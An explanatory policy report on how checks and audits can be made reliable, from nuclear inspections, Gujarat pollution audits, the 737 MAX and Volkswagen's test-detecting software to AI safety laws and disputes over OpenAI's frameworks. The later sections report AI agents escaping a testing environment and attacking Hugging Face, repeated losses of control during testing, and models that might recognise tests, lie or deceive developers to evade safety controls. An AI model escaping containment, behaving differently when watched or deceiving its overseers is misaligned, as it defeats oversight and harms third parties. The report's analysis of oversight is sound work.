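(56 × 55 × 54 × 53) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 0.09

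Inspectors therefore have about a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one empty container. A simple count would miss a thief who took a little from every container, so they also need to measure some of the contents precisely.

These methods verify only what the country has declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were checking its declared material. The IAEA responded with an additional agreement, available since 1997, that gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it.

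### Timely detection

Inspectors also have to arrive in time. The IAEA estimates how long a country would need to turn each kind of nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb, and sets a goal for how soon it should detect a diversion.

| Material | Time needed to convert it | Standard detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
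| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The agency can inspect less often in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

Ideally, the gap between inspections would be shorter than the time needed to make the bomb. Even that may not be enough, because inspectors need time to analyse their samples and governments need time to react. If *w* is the longest gap between inspections, *p* the time needed to reach a conclusion, *r* the time needed to respond and *h* the time needed to complete the harm, a late check can reliably prevent the harm only if:

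*w* + *p* + *r* < *h*

Say a country needs 90 days to make a bomb from used fuel. If inspectors come every 30 days and take 20 days to analyse what they find, other governments have at least 40 days to act. If inspectors come every 90 days, the bomb could be finished before they notice anything is missing.

Monthly inspections are too slow for plutonium metal, because the IAEA estimates that a country might need only ten days to make it into parts for a bomb. Limiting who has such material is safer. The United States does this through its cooperation agreements, which require partner countries to get US consent before they enrich US-supplied nuclear material or extract plutonium from it.

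A check can also detect a false claim without preventing the harm. In 1992, IAEA samples contradicted North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had produced. North Korea refused the further inspections the agency requested, and other governments did not find a response that worked before North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

### When is the harm complete?

A late check works only if it arrives before the harm is complete, but in many regimes the harm builds up over time. If a diverted AI chip lasts five years and officials discover the diversion after six months, they could still prevent 90 per cent of its use, provided they can recover it or switch it off. Location signals could reduce the time needed to notice a missing chip from years to days, but the Chip Security Act would not let anyone disable the chip. According to Infobae, Foster plans a stricter proposal that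 would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. That would provide a way to disable diverted chips, but someone could also mistakenly shut down an honest owner's data centre.

Without such a response, the government has to rely on punishment. Commerce OIG reports that an export case generally takes four to five years to investigate and close. By then, the chip in this example would be nearly worn out. The case may still deter other exporters, but it does little about the chips already delivered.

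A car regulator can order a recall before most of the faulty brakes fail. One design fault in an airliner can kill everyone aboard, so there is good reason to certify the design before it carries passengers. An ineffective cancer drug falls between these cases because it harms patients one after another. If doctors prescribed it at a steady rate, finishing the confirmatory trial and withdrawing the drug after two years instead of four would halve the number of patients who took it, but those treated in the first two years would still have been exposed.

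## Who should do the checking, and who should pay for it?

Checking before giving permission protects the public only if the result is true. The result may be false because the checker depends on the company being checked, or because the company's product can detect the test and behave better during it.

The best evidence on checkers who rely for work on the businesses they check comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. These factories were already operating, so the auditors were checking them after permission had been given. But an auditor who wants to be hired again has the same reason to please the client before a permit is issued as after.

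### Polluters who hired their own auditors

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. Since 1996, the more polluting ones have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their pollution and reports to the plant and the board. The state's High Court designed the system with safeguards. A team can audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board can ban auditors who file false reports.

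These rules did little to make the reports reliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. At the lower price, many auditors probably skipped some measurements. The board trusted the reports so little that it hardly reviewed them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, they randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

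- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random fifth of the readings again, without warning, typically ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

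The colleges' engineers also re-measured pollution at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did.

Auditors also reported that 73 per cent of the plants were just below the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, but the engineers found only 19 per cent in that range. This suggests that the auditors' readings didn't cluster there just because plants clean up only as much as the law requires. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors may have missed these because it is cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to measure the smoke.

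Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Under it, auditors still reported 39 per cent of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the engineers' measurements.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. So replacing bad auditors with good ones does not fully explain the improvement.

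### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants that hired their own auditors. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings shrinks the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations.

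The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. This fits the way the board punishes violations. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's utilities made up less than 10 per cent of the board's actions when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but over 70 per cent when it was more than ten times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had much less to fear from honest reports than the worst polluters did.

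Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions, and that the results might fade if the engineers eventually began colluding with the auditors.

The experiment tested random assignment, central payment, re-checks and higher pay as one package, so its results can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that they helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately.

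The re-checks, random assignment and higher fee probably depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Assigning auditors at random would achieve little if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. The average fee rose by only 21,000 rupees, while an auditor who had previously skipped the measurements had to spend about 26,000 rupees more to do the work properly.

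### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner's design before US airlines can carry passengers in it. For decades, it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the work. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the FAA had authorised the company to run its own certification unit. Boeing chose and paid the unit's members, who reviewed designs and test results and confirmed on the FAA's behalf that they met the rules.

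The FAA gave Boeing more of the certification work as the 737 MAX project went on, including review of the safety analysis of MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor showed it was pointing too high. The FAA approved the design on 8 March 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty sensor readings set off MCAS, killing 346 people.

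Boeing did not tell the FAA about a 2012 simulator session in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot described the result as catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not report it to the agency.

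Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot training group about the extension to lower speeds. The group left MCAS out of its training report, so pilots' manuals did not mention it.

The House investigation blamed "conflicted representation" and a culture of concealment, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In a 2016 Boeing survey, about four in ten of the authorised employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, as Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes.

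Delegation explains only some of what went wrong. The members of the training group were government employees whom Boeing neither chose nor paid, but they relied on what Boeing told them about MCAS. FAA managers also overruled their own specialists and accepted Boeing's position on how much protection the MAX's rudder cables needed from engine debris. An independent checker therefore needs both its own access to the evidence and managers who will support an inconvenient finding.

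### What the 2020 reform changed

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It made four changes that bear directly on these failures:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the review of a critical design feature.
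- The FAA must approve each new employee whom an aircraft manufacturer selects to act on its behalf.
- Those employees can speak directly to FAA safety advisers, and their managers may not interfere with their work.

The law kept delegation, and manufacturers still pay the employees who check their designs. In 2024, an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs. Approving the people who do the checking protects them less than taking over their pay would.

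### The case for delegation

The FAA has too few people to do all the certification work itself. In March 2019, its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that ending delegation would require roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Even with that money, the agency would struggle to recruit specialists who understand a new flight-control system as well as the engineers who spent years designing it. An independent checker who doesn't understand the design may approve a dangerous feature or delay a safe one.

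A manufacturer also has strong reasons to build safe planes. The crashes and the grounding of the MAX cost Boeing billions of dollars, according to *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020). But that loss came years after the decisions about MCAS, whereas engineers and managers faced deadlines every week.

The Gujarat reform would be hard to copy in aviation. Any competent engineer can measure what comes out of a chimney, so an outsider can audit a factory after a day's visit but would learn very little from a day at Boeing. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they first have to learn a client's books, and the same reasoning would apply to a complicated aircraft.

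A sensible compromise is for the regulator to delegate routine work and have its own staff review new or critical features. It needs enough specialists of its own to recognize which features are critical and to question the company's description of them. Otherwise, if the company describes a powerful new system as a minor change, the regulator may delegate the review it most needed to do itself.

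### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the government's emissions test but broke the limits on the road. To sell a new car model in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To get one, it must submit results from an official test procedure, according to Volkswagen's plea agreement with the Department of Justice. The procedure is public and takes place in a laboratory, with the car's wheels turning on rollers.

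Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests from signals such as the car's speed and steering wheel position, and turned the emissions controls fully on during them. In normal driving it reduced the controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Even an honest, independent laboratory would not have exposed the software by repeating the official test.

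Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable measuring equipment to diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Their 2014 results showed one Volkswagen emitting 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests in California.

The regulators asked Volkswagen to explain the difference. The company first blamed technical faults and recalled some cars, but California's tests showed that the recalled cars still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. The California Air Resources Board's release *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits the researchers with raising the questions that led to the discovery.

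By then, Volkswagen had been selling such cars in the United States since the 2009 model year, eventually about 590,000 of them. It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, together about $7,300 per car. The company could afford to pay, so limited liability doesn't explain why the law failed to deter it. More likely, those responsible thought they had little chance of being caught.

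If a subject can recognise a test, the test shows only how the subject behaves while being tested. Suppose regulators examine 1,000 car models, 100 of which contain cheating software. If the software always recognises the laboratory test, all 1,000 models pass, and 10 per cent of those that pass still contain the software. Repeating the laboratory test ten more times would not change that. If a road test detects the software in 80 of the 100 models and passes every model without it, only 20 of the 920 that pass, or about 2 per cent, will contain the software. The same problem arises with any subject that can distinguish a test from ordinary use, including an AI model.

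Hills, traffic and cold weather all affect emissions in road tests, so a compliant car might do badly on an unlucky day, and it is harder to compare two manufacturers fairly. A standard test is still useful because every car faces the same conditions. Regulators can then use less predictable tests to see whether the result holds elsewhere, and investigate large gaps. A week after it publicly accused Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would add screening for software designed to cheat emissions tests to its checks.

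### Conditions for a reliable check

The table compares the arrangements in these cases. The first and third produced false or incomplete results despite rules against dishonesty, and the fourth certified cars that did not comply with the law.

| Check | Who chose the checker? | Who paid? | Who re-checked? | Could the subject predict the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's usual audits | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody | Yes, visits were scheduled |
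| Gujarat's reformed audits | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Independent engineers | The audit, but not the re-check |
| Delegated work on the 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing | The FAA, relying on Boeing's information | Yes, Boeing ran many of the tests |
| Volkswagen's laboratory tests | Volkswagen | Volkswagen | Regulators, using the same procedure | Yes |
| Road tests of Volkswagens | Outside researchers | A non-profit group | California's regulator | No |

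Most auditing rules try to limit conflicts of interest without changing who hires the auditor. After accounting scandals, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body to oversee public companies' auditors and restricted the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted companies to be required to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it. Companies still hire and pay their auditors, as do most federal grant recipients that undergo a single audit.

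Payment can affect a checker's judgement even when the checker has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

A company can pay for the checker while someone else makes the choice. Under its plea agreement, Volkswagen had to hire an independent monitor for three years. The company proposed three candidates, but the Justice Department chose the monitor and could reject all three. Volkswagen also agreed not to employ the monitor for at least two years afterwards, so that the monitor could not hope for a job in return for a favorable report.

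India's national environmental audit rules of 2025 also stop companies from choosing their auditors. Auditors are assigned at random, and those with financial or family links to a project are barred, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, an opinion article, argues that India will also need pooled fees, so that companies don't pay their auditors directly. The Gujarat experiment supports that argument, but it tested random assignment and pooled fees together, so it can't show how well random assignment would work alone.

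Re-checks can be cheap because each auditor handles many clients. If an auditor invents the reports for ten plants and each report has an independent one-in-five chance of a re-check, the chance that at least one is re-checked is about 89 per cent. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch might be innocent, but a run of readings far below the engineers' would be hard to explain. The auditor could then lose the right to work for any client, a much larger loss than one fee.

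The subject can know the chance of a re-check without knowing when it would happen. In Gujarat, everyone knew that the chance was one in five, but the engineers arrived unannounced. A plant that turned on its filters for the auditor's scheduled visit would have had to keep them running afterwards to be sure of passing a re-check.

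## What must AI developers report, and who checks it?

Most laws on advanced AI let developers choose their own safety measures, test their own models and report the results. The laws differ mainly in whether anyone else has to check those reports. By December 2026, the European Union, China and California had rules in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

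### Four kinds of claim

Developers must report how much computation they used to train a model, what risks it poses, whether they are following their own safety framework, and whether anything has gone seriously wrong. A *safety framework* is a document in which a developer explains which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

The amount of computation mainly determines which developers the rules cover. Regulators count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's definitions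 and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Claim | Rule | When due | Who verifies it, and when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | EU AI Act | Within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of knowing that a model will | The European Commission, if it chooses | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more |
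| Training computation | California SB 53 | No separate report of the amount | Nobody routinely | None for the amount itself |
| Risk assessment | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Report to the Commission by release | The Commission, if it chooses, usually late | As above for the EU |
| Risk assessment | California SB 53 | Published before release; summaries on internal use every three months | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue later | $1 million per violation |
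| Security assessment | China's rules on generative AI | Before public release | Officials, early | No permission to launch |
| Following the framework | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | At all times | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue later | $1 million per violation in California; $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| Following the framework | Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | An auditor whom the developer hires, late | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
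| Serious incidents | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The Commission, if it chooses, late | As above for the EU |
| Serious incidents | California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Nobody routinely | $1 million per violation |
| Serious incidents | New York and Illinois | 72 hours | Nobody routinely | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

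The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and the fines are for breaking the AI Act itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance some other way.

### Where the developer's word is enough

Under California's law, which took effect in January 2026, a large developer must publish a safety framework, update it at least once a year and follow it. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a report on the model's abilities, limits and safety assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A risk counts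 as catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

No official or auditor has to examine any of these documents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, presents the law as a way to gather evidence. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, since they have much of the expertise, and gives government bodies the power to verify what they report. But verification is optional, so for most claims the law relies on self-attestation and the threat of a lawsuit.

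The threat of a fine is small for the largest companies. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, points out that the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $1 million in less than half an hour. If skipping a safeguard brought a release forward by even a day, one fine would not cancel the gain, even if the company was certain it would be caught. A lawsuit could still drive away customers or lead to a court order.

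The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks and lets them sue if the company retaliates. This could be more useful than the fine, because the engineers who do a developer's testing can see whether it ran the tests it describes, and few people outside the company can.

New York uses the same basic model with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Neither state requires regular outside review, according to MS Law Group.

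In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Until an external auditor reports, the government has only the companies' word that they are complying.

### Where someone may or must check later

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). From 2028, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether it is following its framework. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its procedures work.

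The auditor is not allowed to have a financial interest in the developer, according to Carahsoft, a technology supplier. But the developer still chooses the auditor, so the auditor has the same reason to please the client as the factory auditors in Gujarat did.

The developer also controls much of what the state sees. It can remove material from the audit report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security before sending it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, according to DLA Piper (2026). The public gets a summary and an edited copy. The developer must keep the audit report for as long as the model exists plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An investigator might therefore be able to obtain the full text later, but would first need a reason to ask for it.

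Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with who should do the checking. SB 813 originally proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. A register would make it easier to bar a bad auditor from all future work.

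The EU leaves more of the checking to the regulator. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or through experts it appoints, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Developers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply with the rules.

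The EU gets some information early. A company planning a large training run usually knows in advance that it will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, so it may have to notify the Commission before the model exists. Signatories of the Code must then send a report on the model's risks by the time they release it. The Commission could start asking questions at either point, but the developer can release the model before the Commission is satisfied with the answers, and an inquiry that finishes after release is a late check.

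The Code requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. Because the developer picks the evaluators, this check has some of the weaknesses of the Illinois audit.

### Where a check comes before release

China has the clearest early check by someone other than the developer. Under its 2023 rules, providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of the service with the internet regulator. In practice, officials also test the model's answers before they accept the filing.

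Those tests focus heavily on political and other prohibited content. A model could pass by refusing to discuss banned subjects and still be good at breaking into computers. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

In the United States, an order that President Trump signed in June 2026 invites developers to voluntarily give the federal government access to their most advanced models before release. An earlier draft set a review period of 90 days, which the signed order cut to 30 after industry objections, according to PPC Land. Fortune (2026) reports that a longer period might have seemed too burdensome for such a competitive industry. Careful developers may find the review useful, but a developer under pressure from an investor can decline it even if its model is dangerous.

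A check before public release also comes too late if the model does harm during testing. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI had not yet released some of the models involved.

### Incidents that the developer must first notice

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. National Law Review describes four kinds:

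- unauthorised access to something like the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves
- a loss of control that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls.

An attack like the one on Hugging Face may not qualify. If agents break into another company's servers and nobody is hurt, the incident doesn't meet the definition of a loss of control. It might still qualify if the agents deceived their developer to escape its controls, but lawyers could argue about what counts as deception by software.

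The month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

Monitoring matters because the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of an incident. Illinois gives developers 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A developer may therefore have to file many reports if it monitors its models closely, and none if it is careless. According to California's later lawsuit, OpenAI claims that it learned of the attack only when the victim, Hugging Face, told it days afterwards. Hugging Face had every reason to report the attack, but a company could not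 have done so if the agents had entered its systems without leaving a trace.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Reports can also be hard to check because people disagree about what the developer promised. This was the central issue in the first public dispute over compliance with SB 53.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by how dangerous their abilities could be. For a model with "High" ability in cybersecurity, it calls for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, a safety report published on 5 February 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, was the first it was treating as High in cybersecurity.

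OpenAI tested whether the model could solve professional hacking puzzles, consistently find weaknesses in real web applications, and carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. It was the company's first model to pass the thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI did not consider this proof that the model belonged in the High category, because the simulated networks lacked the defences of a hardened target. But it couldn't rule that out, so it classified the model as High as a precaution.

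The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the required safeguards against misbehaviour. If so, OpenAI might have broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks and bans misleading statements about compliance.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" but maintained the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had included this explanation in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI also said that its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy.

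The table shows what an investigator would have to establish under each reading.

| | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| When the safeguards are required | The model is High in cybersecurity | The model is High in cybersecurity and has long-range autonomy |
| Facts needed to show a violation | OpenAI's classification, and whether the safeguards were in place | The same facts, plus proof of long-range autonomy |
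| Main difficulty | Finding out which safeguards OpenAI used | No definitive test of long-range autonomy exists |

OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project argued that the company therefore couldn't show that the model lacked this ability, especially since a less advanced OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks independently. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's confidence, but it doesn't prove that the model had the ability. On OpenAI's reading, the answer depends on the model's long-range autonomy, which neither side can measure well.

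The company's defence has a weakness regardless of any measurement, because OpenAI wrote the framework and could have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said he didn't find the wording ambiguous at all. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, adds that two other commentators agreed, and that the safety report itself says its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

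SB 53 turns a company's own document into a legal duty, so a court might hesitate over how to treat unclear wording in it. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they are also reluctant to fine anyone for breaking an unclear rule, and either approach could apply.

Gallagher also notes that no independent body could settle the question before the model went on sale. Someone with authority could have ruled early on what the framework meant by reading two documents, without access to the model, and told OpenAI which safeguards to put in place.

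### What the authorities have done since

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took no public position on the claim. In February his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. That month he was also building his office's expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*.

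California Attorney General Bonta acted publicly against OpenAI only after the attack on Hugging Face. In early August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its testing environment was isolated. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the end of that month. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) lists his other work on AI, including an investigation of images made with xAI's Grok, but does not mention GPT-5.3-Codex.

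On 16 November, he sued OpenAI. The suit makes one claim under California's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Both rely on laws much older than SB 53, although the unfair competition law also covers unlawful practices, which can include breaches of other statutes.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, then missed signs that agents had escaped. It states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

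OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

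Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. The court could count violations differently. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it far more.

The claim about oversight is easier to test than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. The agents reached the internet and attacked a company, so a court can see that the testing environment failed to contain them without needing a theory of long-range autonomy. The court still has to decide whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading at the time. But the evidence is this clear only because the attack had already happened.

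### Promises that an auditor could prove false

In September 2026, the Midas Project made a second complaint that is much easier to check than its first. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, provides for rating each new model from one to three in four risk areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, which relays a Fortune report.

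Anyone can check the three reports for the ratings. OpenAI denies breaking the law. It says that the Preparedness Framework is still the basis of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations. The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control. An investigator could ask OpenAI for its ratings and when it made them. If OpenAI had none, that would be strong evidence that it hadn't followed the document. If it had rated the models privately, the remaining question would be whether it had to publish the results.

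A commitment can set a precise limit without making clear which models it covers. In August 2025, xAI committed not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Another xAI model later scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. That may be a coincidence, but the Gujarat auditors also reported a suspicious number of factories just inside the limits that applied to them.

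Google's framework relies on judgement instead. In it, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", but the framework sets no threshold for a material increase. In February 2026, Google updated a version of its Gemini model, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Most people would call that increase material. Google first said that its existing evaluations covered the update, then that it had done additional ones.

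Legally requiring companies to keep their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a new document to comply with it and left its more detailed safety policy voluntary. Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. An auditor who checked Anthropic against that document would probably find that the company complied.

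Illinois's auditors will face this problem from 2028, because they will judge each developer against a framework the developer wrote. They must also assess "internal controls", a term the law doesn't define, as DLA Piper points out. If an auditor had to decide whether OpenAI's February safeguards were adequate, the auditor's independence would not make the framework any clearer.

Gallagher would have an independent body write the standards, as one does for American companies' accounting rules. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has called SB 53's flexibility arguably a strength because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best methods. That is a good reason to keep technical tests out of a statute, but the state could let developers choose their own safeguards and still require them to specify, for each promise, which models it covers, what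 result triggers it, what the company will then do and by when. For example, a developer could promise to have a named monitoring system running on every internal copy of any model it treats as High in cybersecurity before releasing that model. An auditor could check this by comparing the release date with the system's logs, without needing to know how autonomous the model was.

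## How can a developer's reported computing use be checked?

The amount of computation used to train a model is easier to check than most of what AI developers report. A training run uses a certain number of chips for a certain time, and it leaves invoices, logs and electricity bills. A checker can estimate the total separately from the model and from the hardware, then compare the two estimates.

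### Two ways to estimate the total

A language model consists of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It learns from text split into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the chips run the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. They then work backwards to find out how to improve the parameters, which takes about four. In a standard dense model, every token uses every parameter, so:

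training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission (2025) guidelines on the AI Act give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters, which takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion tokens.

The hardware estimate ignores the model and counts what the chips did:

training computation = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

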